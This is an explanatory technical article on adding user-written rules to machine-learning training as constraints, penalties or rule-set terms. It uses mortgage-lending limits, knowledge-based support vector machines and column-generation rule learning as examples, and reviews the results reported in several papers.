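# User-supplied rules as constraints in machine-learning training, and when revising them helps

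## What a rule is and where it can enter training

A machine-learning model is a program that learns how to decide from past examples rather than from instructions written in advance. Training adjusts the model until its answers roughly match the recorded answers for those examples. But people who work on a task often already know part of the answer. For example, a loan officer knows the lending limits, and a doctor knows which drug has to come before which. A user rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this label" that a person supplies or edits, rather than one a program learns from data.

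Researchers have combined such rules with learning since around 1990, under many names. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) proposed "informed machine learning" as an umbrella term for the field and defined it as learning from data together with prior knowledge that exists apart from the data and enters training explicitly. A written rule is explicit because people can later point to it, check it and change it. They can't do this with the expertise engineers have always used to choose which columns of a table to feed to a model, because that expertise is only implicit in the design.

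A mortgage lender's rule, for example, might reject an application if the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the home) is at least 90%, or if the loan exceeds 3.5 times the applicant's yearly income. *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (Nair, 2023) uses almost exactly this rule, which is close to real regulation. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Targeted Amendment to Mortgage Measures for Principal Home Bridging Loans* (2026) lists a ceiling of 90% of the home's value for a principal home, and income ceilings of 4 times income for first-time buyers and 3.5 times for everyone else.

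### Features, labels and rule sets

The lender's records form a table with one row per past application. The columns that describe the application (loan, home value, income, age) are its features, written $x$. The decision is its label, written $y$, which is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "approve". A loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions depart from the labels; the simplest loss counts mistakes. Training searches for values of the model's adjustable numbers, written $\theta$, that make the loss $L(\theta)$ as small as possible. A model can achieve a small loss by memorising quirks of the table, so developers keep some rows, called held-out test data, out of training and measure accuracy on those.

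Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, spell out the parts of a rule. A condition consists of a feature, a comparison and a value, such as "age < 29". Several conditions joined by "and" form a conjunction, also called a clause, and a case satisfies the clause only if every condition holds. A rule attaches a label to a clause. Its coverage is the set of cases that satisfy the clause $s$ in a dataset $D$:

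$$\mathrm{cov}(s, D) = \{(x, y) \in D : x \text{ satisfies } s\}$$

The test does not use the label $y$, so a rule can cover a case whose recorded label contradicts the rule. For example, suppose an applicant who earns €110,000 requests a loan of €360,000 on a home worth €390,000. The loan-to-value ratio is about 92% and the loan is about 3.3 times income, so the value condition covers this application but the income condition does not.

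A rule set is a collection of rules used together as a classifier. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) study rule sets in the form "or of ands", which give the positive label when all the conditions in at least one rule hold. Their example labels a borrower high-risk if the borrower has fewer than five accounts, or has at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt. The mortgage example has the same form, with one condition in each rule. Adding a condition to a rule with "and" reduces the number of cases that rule covers, while adding a rule with "or" increases the number the whole set covers.

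If the mortgage rule set were used as a complete classifier, it would approve every application it does not cover, which no lender wants. The Central Bank of Ireland states that its limits do not replace lenders' own judgement of who can afford a loan. As a user rule, the mortgage rule set therefore decides some applications and leaves the others to whatever the model can learn from the records.

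*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) defines a constraint more broadly, as any logical statement that limits the outputs a model may sensibly give for a case. This includes relations between outputs, such as the rule that any picture labelled "shark" must also be labelled "fish".

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and fixed penalties

Let $v(\theta)$ be the number of training applications that the mortgage rule covers and the model nevertheless approves. Let $k$ be the number of exceptions the lender will tolerate, which may be zero. A hard constraint is a condition that the trained model must satisfy:

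$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\theta) \le k$$

A model with more than $k$ violations is out of the running, however accurate it is.

A soft constraint may be broken at a price. The optimisation gains a slack variable $s$, which measures by how much the model overshoots the limit, and a penalty weight $c$, which sets the price of each unit of overshoot:

$$\min_{\theta,\, s} L(\theta) + c\,s \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\theta) \le k + s, \quad s \ge 0$$

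A fixed penalty drops the limit altogether and charges for every violation:

$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta) + c\,v(\theta)$$

If $k$ is zero, the soft constraint and the fixed penalty are the same problem, because the slack then equals the number of violations. They differ once the lender tolerates some exceptions, as real lenders do. Under the Irish regulations, lenders can place up to 15% of the value of their lending to home buyers in loans above the limits.

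Suppose a lender tolerates 10 violations of a rule and has three candidate models. Model A makes 60 mistakes on the records and violates the rule 30 times, model B makes 72 mistakes with 10 violations, and model C makes 75 mistakes with none. The hard constraint selects B, the most accurate model within the limit. The soft constraint also selects B if the penalty weight is above 0.6. The fixed penalty never selects B at any weight. It selects A when the weight is below 0.5, although A has three times the allowed violations, and C when the weight is above 0.5, although C is less accurate than B and the lender would have accepted B's violations.

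*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because a penalty weight sets the rate at which training trades accuracy for compliance but not the level of compliance. When the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), some weight reproduces the constrained solution, though someone still has to find it. Neural network training problems are rarely convex, and when they aren't, there may be no such weight.

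Ramirez and colleagues also tested a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that raises the weight while the model violates the constraint, and lowers it when there is room to spare, hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer search between two of their weights might well have found one that works, so the test is stronger evidence that a suitable weight is hard to find than that none exists. The search can take considerable work because each weight tried requires a full training run.

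They advise using constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences. A regulator's lending limit is a requirement. A loan officer's hunch that frequent job changes are a bad sign is a preference, and a hard constraint would give it more weight than it deserves. One optimisation can include both. Dash and colleagues put a hard limit on the total length of a rule set so that people can read it, but they allow the rule set to miss positive cases, adding one unit of loss for each.

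If a hard constraint applies to the model's behaviour on the training data, the model may satisfy it there and still break it on new data, such as next month's applications.

### How much the person knows at the start

The formulas above assume that someone can write the rule down before training begins. Regulation, safety limits and standard business procedures often allow this.

Often a person knows only part of a rule. The lender may be sure that the size of the loan relative to income matters, but not know whether the threshold should be 3.5 or 4.2. Such a partial rule is called a template. Nair handles templates by adding a penalty for each learned rule that grows with its distance from the template. The data then determine the missing threshold, while the penalty keeps the search near what the person had in mind.

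A program can also fill the gaps by querying a person. *Learning Constraints from Examples* (De Raedt, Passerini and Teso, 2018) describes the membership query, a question about whether one particular case is acceptable. Suppose the program's current rule accepts applicants who have a loan-to-value ratio below 90%, a loan of at most 3.5 times income, and an age of at least 25. It shows the officer a 23-year-old who meets both lending limits. The program deletes the age condition if the officer would approve the loan and keeps it otherwise. This is easy for the person, who judges cases and never has to formulate a rule, but it depends on the program having the right conditions among its candidates.

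Sometimes a person cannot state any rule until they see what the model has learned. People find it easier to spot a bad reason than to list all the good ones. The model then first learns from the data alone, an explanation algorithm summarises its behaviour as rules, and the person edits them. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) give examples of such edits in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*: changing an age from 26 to 30, deleting a condition on gender, and adding a condition that the applicant has a job. One such edit changes how the model treats many cases, and the person can predict its effect better than that of adjusting a feature's importance. Alkan and colleagues note that when a new policy lowers the age at which applicants qualify, the user can change only the conditions that mention age and keep the rest of the model's reasoning.

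### Where a rule can enter

Once a rule exists, developers have a choice of places to put it.

| Place | What developers do | With the mortgage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Restrict the search to models that satisfy the rule, or charge for slack | Exclude models that approve covered applications |
| Loss | Add a term that grows with each violation | Add a fixed charge for each covered application the model approves |
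| Training data | Relabel, remove or create examples | Relabel old approvals that the rule covers as rejections |
| Rewards | Score the model's outputs and train it towards higher scores | Take points off an output that recommends approval against the rule |
| Output after training | Check each prediction and override it if necessary | Replace "approve" with "reject" whenever the rule applies |

With a fairly simple model, a rule can go straight into the optimisation as a constraint. *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) treats each rule as a region of the feature space that belongs to one class, and adds those regions to the optimisation that fits a linear classifier. Neural networks need a different treatment because their training uses the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in $\theta$, and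 a rule that is simply true or false has no slope. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) describes the common remedy of replacing "and", "or" and "if–then" with arithmetic that varies smoothly between true and false.

Developers can also build rules into the model's structure. KBANN, an early system that Giunchiglia and colleagues trace to 1989, turned rules into a neural network. The facts in a rule became input units, intermediate conclusions became hidden units, and final conclusions became outputs. Training then adjusted the connections between them. Some newer networks end in a layer that produces only outputs consistent with the rules, which guarantees compliance on new cases too.

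An override after training takes effect at once because it needs no retraining. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) presents such a system, which returns the label from the user's rule alongside the adjusted prediction for settings such as regulatory compliance, where the rule must take precedence. The underlying model does not change, though, and Alkan and colleagues warn that it becomes hard to maintain as such patches accumulate. They prefer to change the training data so that the retrained model follows the rules without patches.

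### Why people use rules, and what rules cost

The most obvious reason to use a rule is a lack of data. If only a dozen past applications had a loan-to-value ratio above 90%, a model has few examples to learn from, but the rule gives the decision for every such case in one line.

A change of policy immediately creates the same shortage, even for a lender with millions of records. On 1 January 2023, the Irish income limit for first-time buyers rose from 3.5 to 4 times income. Staff at the Central Bank of Ireland found that loans clustered sharply at 3.5 in 2022 and at 4 in 2023. A model trained on the 2022 loans would have learned the old limit, and collecting enough new loans to correct it would have taken months, whereas someone could have updated the number in a rule the same day.

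Data can also contain errors, as when clerks mistype incomes or record the wrong decision. Teso and colleagues discuss a subtler fault, in which a model relies on something that happens to accompany the label in the training data, such as a watermark on certain images. The model scores well in development but fails once the watermark is gone. A person who knows that the watermark is irrelevant can rule it out.

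These benefits come with two drawbacks. The first is that the rule has to fit the features in the data. The current Irish limits differ for first-time buyers, so a lender whose table has no column for "first-time buyer" cannot write them as a rule. Even "loan exceeds 3.5 times income" is a problem for rule learners that compare one column at a time with a fixed number, because someone has to compute the ratio and add it as a column. Judgement based on an interview or a feeling about the applicant may be impossible to record in any column. Nair points out that the difficulty extends to testing. If a person adds a rule because the data lack some situation, the held-out test data probably lack it too. For example, a model that correctly applied the 2023 limit would score worse than its predecessor on test loans from 2022.

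The other drawback is that the rule may be wrong. *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (2021) assumes that experts' rules are imperfect and noisy, but still collects them because they contain information the system lacks. A rule can also be right for most cases and wrong for a small group of them. In April 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland exempted certain bridging loans from the income limit because borrowers repay them by selling their old home, so income matters less. Two experts' rules may also contradict each other. Alkan and colleagues call rules conflicting when their coverages overlap and their labels differ. They suggest removing the overlap from both rules, giving it a mixture of the two labels, or asking the experts to agree.

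When a rule contradicts the data, the penalty weight largely determines which one the model follows. Nair observes that a larger weight makes a user rule "stickier" in the final model. This happens even if the rule is wrong, which is why some methods use the data to revise the rule.

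## Rules as constraints on a linear classifier

The formulas above count violations only among the applications in the lender's records. Fung and colleagues found a way to impose a rule on every possible application. Their method is exact for a linear classifier and a rule with linear conditions. Researchers who extended it to curved boundaries had to give up some exactness.

### The classifier without rules

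A linear classifier scores a case $x$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. This score is $w'x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The classifier gives the positive label if the score is above a threshold $\gamma$ and the negative label otherwise. The cases that score exactly $\gamma$ form the boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat plane if there are three.

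A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier whose training tries to leave a gap on both sides of the boundary. Positive cases should score at least $\gamma + 1$ and negative cases at most $\gamma - 1$. If the label $d_i$ of case $i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ (instead of 1 or 0, as before), one inequality covers both demands. Each case also gets a slack variable $\xi_i$ for its shortfall:

$$\min_{w,\gamma,\xi}\; \nu\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_j |w_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i(w'x_i - \gamma) + \xi_i \ge 1, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

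The penalty weight $\nu$ sets how heavily errors on the data count. The second term keeps the weights small, which widens the gap, and a wide gap tends to help on new cases. Once a standard trick has removed the absolute values, the objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which off-the-shelf software can solve efficiently. Most SVMs use squared weights instead, which usually makes training slower.

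### From a region to a few inequalities

A rule describes the region $\{x : Bx \le b\}$ of the feature space. Each row of $B$, with the matching entry of $b$, holds one condition, so joining another condition with "and" adds a row. Unlike the rule's coverage, the region includes cases that are in no dataset. A labelled training case is then a region containing a single point. *A theoretical framework for supervised learning from regions* (Gnecco, Gori and colleagues, 2012) later developed this view into a general theory.

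A condition can combine several features. "The loan is at least 3.5 times income" becomes $3.5 \times \text{income} - \text{loan} \le 0$, so the lender does not have to add a column for the loan-to-income ratio.

A rule with the positive label demands that its whole region lie beyond the gap on the positive side:

$$Bx \le b \;\Longrightarrow\; w'x \ge \gamma + 1$$

This is a separate inequality for every $x$ in the region, so there are infinitely many, but a solver needs a finite list. Checking the rule only on the training cases would make the list finite, but then the rule would have no effect in places without data, where the lender needs it most.

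The solution comes from Farkas' theorem, a classical result about when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. The rule holds if no $x$ satisfies both $Bx \le b$ and $w'x < \gamma + 1$. As long as the region is not empty, this is true exactly when there is a list of numbers $u$, one for each condition, such that

$$B'u + w = 0, \qquad b'u + \gamma + 1 \le 0, \qquad u \ge 0$$

where $B'$ is $B$ with rows and columns swapped. It is easy to see why such a $u$ is enough. Take any case $x$ in the region. The first equation makes $w'x$ equal to $-u'Bx$. Since $Bx \le b$ and no entry of $u$ is negative, $-u'Bx$ is at least $-b'u$, and the second condition makes that at least $\gamma + 1$:

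$$w'x = -u'Bx \ge -b'u \ge \gamma + 1$$

Conversely, by Farkas' theorem, such a $u$ exists whenever the rule holds and its region is not empty, so the new conditions never exclude a classifier that obeys the rule. If the region is empty because the rule's conditions contradict each other, such as "age at least 60 and at most 50", the rule holds trivially for every classifier, but there may be no such $u$.

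The person who writes the rule fixes $B$ and $b$. The unknowns $w$, $\gamma$ and $u$ are never multiplied together, so the conditions can go directly into the linear program.

If age, $x$, is the only feature, the rule "age ≥ 60 implies positive" has the condition $-x \le -60$ in the required form, so $B = -1$ and $b = -60$. The equation $B'u + w = 0$ gives $u = w$, and since $u$ cannot be negative, $w \ge 0$. The other condition becomes $-60w + \gamma + 1 \le 0$, or $60w \ge \gamma + 1$. Together, these mean that the score must not fall with age and that a 60-year-old's score must reach the positive edge of the margin.

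The values $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 5$ pass this test. They put the boundary at age 50 and give a 60-year-old a score of 6, which is exactly $\gamma + 1$. If $\gamma$ rises to 5.5, the boundary moves to 55. The classifier still labels every 60-year-old positive, but it breaks the constraint because a 60-year-old still scores 6 and now needs 6.5.

### When the rules cannot all hold

Two sensible rules can be impossible to satisfy together without rejecting everyone. Let "reject" be the positive label and let the features be loan, home value and income, in that order. The rule "loan at least 90% of value" gives $B = (-1,\ 0.9,\ 0)$ and $b = 0$, so the weights must have the form $w = u_1 \times (1,\ -0.9,\ 0)$. The rule "loan at least 3.5 times income" requires $w = u_2 \times (1,\ 0,\ -3.5)$. Only all-zero weights fit both forms, and since $\gamma$ must be at most $-1$, the classifier rejects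 everyone. This happens because the applications that neither rule rejects form a wedge, and a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot match the wedge's corner.

Fung and colleagues therefore make the rules soft. For each rule with the positive label, numbered $k$, they add slack variables to both conditions:

$$-r_k \le B_k'u_k + w \le r_k, \qquad b_k'u_k + \gamma + 1 \le \rho_k$$

Rules with the negative label get mirror-image versions. The objective gains a charge for all these slacks, with penalty weight $\mu$:

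$$\min\; \nu \sum_i \xi_i + \mu \sum_k \Big(\sum_j r_{kj} + \rho_k\Big) + \sum_j |w_j|$$

The slacks measure rather awkward quantities. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues explain in *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods* that $r$ measures how far the rule's region would have to rotate to agree with the classifier, and $\rho$ how far it would have to shift. They point out that people often want to correct a rule in other ways, such as by making its region smaller. The slacks also don't count the applications that break the rule, so a lender willing to tolerate ten exceptions cannot translate that number into a value of $\mu$.

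If $\mu = 0$, breaking a rule carries no penalty and the result is an ordinary SVM. If $\nu = 0$, errors on the data carry no penalty and the rules alone determine the classifier. This requires at least one rule for each label, because with only positive rules the optimal solution is to set every weight to zero and label everything positive.

Fung and colleagues choose values for both weights between these extremes using a tuning set, a held-out part of the training data. In *Online Learning with Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues varied $\mu$ on artificial data, using a version of the method that learns from one case at a time. Small values gave the same results as having no rules. With large values, the error dropped quickly at first, but the classifier settled on a worse boundary because the rules outweighed the data. A value in between, 0.001, worked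 best.

### Which parts of a rule matter

In an ordinary SVM, deleting every training case except the support vectors leaves the classifier unchanged. Fung and colleagues found that conditions in a rule can also be deleted without changing the classifier if their entries of $u$ are zero in the final solution. They call the remaining conditions support constraints.

Two rules that doctors use to predict whether breast cancer will return make a good example. The first rule predicts recurrence if the cancer has spread to at least five lymph nodes and the tumour measures at least 4 cm. The second predicts no recurrence if it has spread to no nodes and the tumour measures at most 1.9 cm. Let $w_L$ be the weight on the number of nodes and $w_T$ the weight on tumour size. As hard constraints, the two rules amount to

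$$w_L \ge 0, \quad w_T \ge 0, \quad 5w_L + 4w_T \ge \gamma + 1, \quad 1.9\,w_T \le \gamma - 1$$

Subtracting the last inequality from the one before it gives $5w_L + 2.1w_T \ge 2$. Without data, training only has to minimise $w_L + w_T$. A unit of $w_L$ contributes 5 towards the required 2 and a unit of $w_T$ only 2.1, so the minimum is at $w_L = 0.4$ and $w_T = 0$, with $\gamma = 1$. This classifier predicts recurrence for anyone with three or more affected nodes, whatever the size of the tumour. The two conditions on tumour size therefore have no effect, and the doctors could have left them out.

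However, the same rules can give a different classifier if the units change. If the table records tumour size in millimetres, the combined inequality becomes $5w_L + 21w_T \ge 2$, and the smallest total weight that satisfies it is all on tumour size. The new classifier predicts recurrence for tumours larger than 29.5 mm and ignores the lymph nodes. Developers usually rescale features to a common range before they train an SVM, but without data the classifier then depends heavily on the chosen range, when the rules were supposed to determine it. Fung and colleagues do not give the weights of the classifier they built from these rules, so it may differ from both of these.

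A zero in $u$ also means that the classifier satisfies a broader rule than the person wrote, because removing a condition enlarges the region where the rule applies. A doctor reviewing the rules might want to know that, in the version with centimetres, the classifier predicts recurrence for everyone with five or more affected nodes, including those with small tumours, whom the doctors' rules don't cover.

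Sometimes a whole rule is superfluous, as when "age ≥ 70 implies positive" is added to "age ≥ 60 implies positive". Giannini and Maggini (2019), in *Conditions for Unnecessary Logical Constraints in Kernel Machines*, prove that if a hard constraint follows logically from the others, removing it does not change the optimal solutions. A constraint that does not follow from the others may still be unnecessary on a particular dataset. They also warn that a solver may report a constraint as active even though another, equally good set of multipliers for the same solution would give it no role.

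### Two tests on real data

Fung and colleagues first tried the method on distinguishing promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, from other DNA sequences. The dataset has only 106 sequences, so they trained on 105, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. They converted 14 rules expressing biologists' knowledge into 64 regions. None of the training sequences satisfied any of the rules, so the rules alone could not tell promoters from other sequences.

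| Method | Uses the rules | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| KBANN (neural network built from the rules) | Yes | 4 |
| SVM with rules as constraints | Yes | 5 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 8 |
| Ordinary SVM of the same type | No | 9 |
| O'Neill's method (filters suggested by a biologist) | No | 12 |
| Nearest-neighbour method | No | 13 |
| Decision tree | No | 19 |

A rule can improve a linear classifier even if it matches no case in the data. The classifier's boundary is flat, so when the region a rule covers forces the boundary to tilt, it tilts everywhere, including where the data are. A rule about extreme, textbook promoters therefore affects how the classifier treats ordinary ones.

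The cleanest comparison is between the two SVMs, and the difference of four sequences is encouraging but thin evidence. KBANN and the SVM with rules differ by only one sequence, which is too little to show which is more accurate, although the SVM is a much simpler model and needs only a standard solver. Fung and colleagues also tried 169 combinations of $\nu$ and $\mu$, with 13 values for each, which is a lot of tuning for a dataset of this size.

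The other test applied the doctors' two rules on recurrence within 60 months to 110 patients. The rules covered only 32 patients and were right about 22 of them. Fung and colleagues put the rules' accuracy at 20%, counting the 78 patients without a prediction as errors. They then set $\nu = 0$ and built a classifier from the rules without training data. It was right for 66.4% of the patients. An SVM trained on the data reached 66.2% in ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the cases and testing on the rest, ten times in all.

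The improvement from 20% to 66.4% comes mostly from classifying more patients. The rules covered only 32 patients and were already right for 69% of them. If the classifier followed both rules, which a straight line can easily do here, it must have been right for about 51 of the other 78 patients, or 65%. So the method extended the rules to patients they didn't cover with little loss of accuracy, which is useful in itself.

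The tie with the data-trained SVM is harder to interpret. Adding the training data to the rules brought no noticeable improvement, perhaps because the two rules already contained everything a linear classifier can learn from these features, or perhaps because recurrence is hard to predict from them. The paper also doesn't report the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, so we can't tell how good 66% is. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a hospital with rules but no records yet may be able to start with a classifier about as good as the one it would later learn from a hundred patients.

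### Larger tables and curved boundaries

Qin, Tang and colleagues (2014) calculate in *HIPAD* that the original version of the method adds at least $2m$ variables and $2m$ constraints for a table with $m$ features. That hardly matters for a mortgage lender, but gene-expression tables can have thousands of columns. *HIPAD* replaces the slacks $r$ with a squared penalty, which makes the problem much smaller, and combines it with automatic feature selection.

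Qin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 features and 200 training cases. Some features separated the two classes well in the test data but were uninformative in the training data, and the rules concerned exactly those features. The classifier with rules reached 99% accuracy, against 86.1% for a standard SVM. With 50,000 features and 500 training cases, the figures were 98.8% and 74.8%. The standard SVM had neither rules nor feature selection, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the rules. The researchers also wrote the rules from the distributions that generated the data, an advantage no real expert has. Still, this is a clear example of rules directing training towards features that the training data alone would not have shown to be useful.

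A flat boundary is often too crude, as the mortgage example shows. Kernel classifiers can draw curved boundaries by comparing each new case with the training cases. But Farkas' theorem applies to linear inequalities, so the equivalence no longer holds when the boundary is curved. Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2003), in *Knowledge-Based Nonlinear Kernel Classifiers*, avoided this problem by applying a theorem of the same family to the linear version first and adding the kernel afterwards. As a result, the constraint is no longer quite the rule the person wrote. On an artificial checkerboard of 16 squares, with one training point at the centre of each, accuracy was 89.66% without rules and 98.5% with rules describing parts of just two squares.

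Mangasarian and Wild, in *Nonlinear Knowledge-Based Classification*, keep the rule in its original form and allow regions of any shape, but they enforce the rule only at a finite set of points. They report that rules cut the error in predicting breast-cancer recurrence within 24 months from 18.06% to 9.03%. However, they drew the regions themselves, without a doctor, around patients whose cancer had returned, and they could see every label, including those of the test patients. The result is therefore not evidence that doctors' rules help. They disclose this and describe the regions as a simulation of a surgeon's advice. The baseline was also weak, because 81.9% of the patients stayed free of cancer, so a model that always predicted "no recurrence" would have had almost exactly the same error as their classifier without rules.

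Maclin and colleagues simplify the method further by applying each rule only to individual cases that satisfy its conditions, which can be training cases, unlabelled cases or randomly generated ones. This is faster, and in their artificial test it was at least as accurate as the original approach, especially when they generated a few extra cases for rules that matched little data. However, it gives no guarantee for the rest of the region a rule covers.

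In *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025) use a different method to obtain a similar guarantee for neural networks. They train one network for accuracy and a second, simpler model solely to satisfy the constraints for every input in a given range. The final output blends the two, using just enough of the second to remove any violation. Their constraints limit numerical outputs, such as quantities that must add up to a total, and each set of permitted outputs must be convex.

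### Learning from one case at a time

The original method needs all the training data at once. Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues, in *Online Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, adapted it to data that arrive case by case. Each rule implies its own estimate of the weights, and $\bar r$ is the average of these estimates. When the current classifier gets a case wrong, or right by too small a margin, the algorithm first corrects the weights for that case, which gives $\tilde w$. It then moves them towards the rules:

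$$w_{\text{new}} = \kappa\,\tilde w + (1-\kappa)\,\bar r, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1 + m\mu}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rules. With two rules and $\mu = 0.5$, the new weights come half from the data and half from the rules. The algorithm also adjusts each rule's $u$ during training, but the rule stays as the expert wrote it. In the later paper *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, by Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, training can also change the rules.

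This version was tested more extensively than the 2002 one. One test used rules that a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had written for assigning tuberculosis samples to six lineages. Some rules identified a lineage and others ruled one out. The agency had collected DNA fingerprints of almost 38,000 samples. For each lineage, Kunapuli and colleagues trained the classifier on 50 randomly chosen samples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times. With the rules, its accuracy rose significantly faster than that of three online algorithms without rules, and in some cases it reached a level that the others did not. For two of the lineages, the rules were so good that the classifier needed almost no examples.

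Kunapuli and colleagues saw the same faster start on a diabetes dataset, using two rules they wrote from a public health website. One predicts diabetes if body mass index is at least 30 and blood glucose is at least 126. They expect that algorithms without rules would often catch up given enough data.

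## Adding known rules to the search for a rule set

A linear classifier cannot follow both mortgage rules because its boundary has no corners, but a rule set can contain both as the lender wrote them, along with rules that a program has learned from the records. Learning those rules is hard because the program has to find a few good ones among an enormous number of possible rules. Dash and colleagues developed a way to do this, and Nair extended it to take account of rules that a person already knows.

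### Choosing among all possible rules

The method needs yes/no features, so developers first convert every column. Dash and colleagues compare each numerical column with thresholds that divide the cases into ten equal groups, so income might become "income ≤ €40,000", "income > €40,000" and so on. The lender's limit of 3.5 times income needs its own yes/no feature.

Any conjunction of these features is a possible rule, so $d$ features allow up to $2^d - 1$ rules (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*), which is more than a billion for thirty features.

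Each conjunction $k$ gets a variable $w_k$, which is 1 if the rule set includes it and 0 if not. Let $P$ be the positive cases, $K_i$ the conjunctions that case $i$ satisfies, and $z_k$ the number of negative cases that satisfy conjunction $k$. The variable $\xi_i$ is 1 if the rule set misses positive case $i$. The search is then

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; H, \qquad \text{where} \quad H = \sum_k z_k w_k + \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i$$

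$$\text{subject to} \quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\; (i \in P), \qquad \sum_k c_k w_k \le C, \qquad w_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its first constraint requires each positive case either to satisfy a selected rule or to count as missed. The second is the hard limit on length mentioned earlier. Dash and colleagues set the complexity $c_k$ of a rule to one plus its number of conditions, while Nair counts only the conditions. The two mortgage rules together therefore use 4 units of the budget $C$ by Dash and colleagues' count and 2 by Nair's. A small budget also makes it harder for the program to fit quirks of the data.

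The objective $H$ is the Hamming loss, the number of rules one would have to add or remove to classify every case correctly. A missed positive adds 1 to the loss, but a false positive adds 1 for every selected rule that covers it. Both mortgage rules cover an application with a loan-to-value ratio of 92% and a loan of 3.8 times income, so if the lender approved it, this false positive adds 2.

Lawless and colleagues explain that counting each mistake only once requires a separate constraint for each pairing of a negative case with a rule it satisfies, which makes the program far too large. The Hamming loss needs none of these constraints, but its double counting makes overlapping rules look worse than they are. If two rules wrongly cover the same ten applications, they add 20 to the loss but only 10 mistakes.

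### Column generation

Nobody can give a solver a billion variables, and a good rule set uses only a handful of them. Column generation, a standard technique for very large linear programs, adds variables only when they might help. (Each variable is a column in the solver's table, hence the name.) It goes like this:

1. Start with a small pool of conjunctions and let each $w_k$ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program.
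2. Solve it and read off two kinds of price. The price $\mu_i$ of a positive case, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the loss would fall if the demand to cover that case were relaxed. The price $\lambda$ of the budget is the rate at which the loss would fall if $C$ increased.
3. Use these prices to search for conjunctions outside the pool that would reduce the loss, and add them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such conjunction exists. Then require whole values again and choose the best rule set from the pool.

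The test in step 3 is the reduced cost of a conjunction:

$$\text{reduced cost} = (\text{negative cases covered}) - \sum_{\text{positive cases covered}} \mu_i + \lambda\, c_k$$

A negative value means that adding the conjunction could lower the objective. Suppose the current pool covers none of six rejected applications, so each has a price of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The conjunction "loan-to-value ratio at least 90%" has complexity 2 by Dash and colleagues' count. If it covers five of the six and also two approved applications, its reduced cost is $2 - 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = -2$, and it joins the pool. If the pool could already cover those five without raising the objective, their prices would be zero and the conjunction would not join.

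Finding the conjunction with the lowest reduced cost is also an integer program, called the pricing problem. But it has one yes/no variable for each feature, which decides whether to include that feature in the conjunction, plus one variable for each case. With thirty features, there are thirty of these yes/no variables instead of a billion.

Once no conjunction has a negative reduced cost, the fractional solution gives a lower limit on the loss of any rule set within the budget. If the limit is 17.3, no rule set can have a loss below 18, so one that achieves 18 is the best possible on the training data. Step 4 may miss the best rule set if it needs a conjunction that was never added to the pool, but the limit still shows how far the answer could be from the best. Dash and colleagues can solve the pricing problem fully with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred yes/no features.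 For larger tables, they use time limits, random samples and a quick heuristic, and usually lose the guarantee.

On 15 datasets, RIPPER, an older program that builds rules greedily, was never more than one percentage point more accurate than column generation, and its rule sets were often much longer. On data about a bank's marketing calls, both reached about 90% accuracy, but the average complexity was 10 for column generation and 56 for RIPPER. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is too large for a person to read, was more accurate on ten of the datasets, by up to 3.6 points.

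### A price for dropping a user rule

Let $U$ be the set of user rules and $n$ the number of training cases. Nair adds one term to the objective:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; H + c_u\, n \sum_{k \in U} (1 - w_k)$$

The quantity $1 - w_k$ is 0 if the rule set includes user rule $k$ and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving out a user rule therefore adds a penalty of $c_u n$, so the optimisation drops the rule only if doing so reduces the Hamming loss by at least that amount.

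With 200 training cases and $c_u = 0.05$, the penalty for dropping a user rule is 10. If a user rule adds 12 false positives but covers 4 positive cases that the other rules miss, it increases the loss by $12 - 4 = 8$. This is less than 10, so the search keeps the rule. With 15 false positives, the increase would be 11, and the search would drop it.

This calculation assumes the budget has room for another rule. If the user rule replaces a learned rule that would have prevented another 3 errors, keeping it adds $8 + 3 = 11$ errors, and the optimisation drops it after all.

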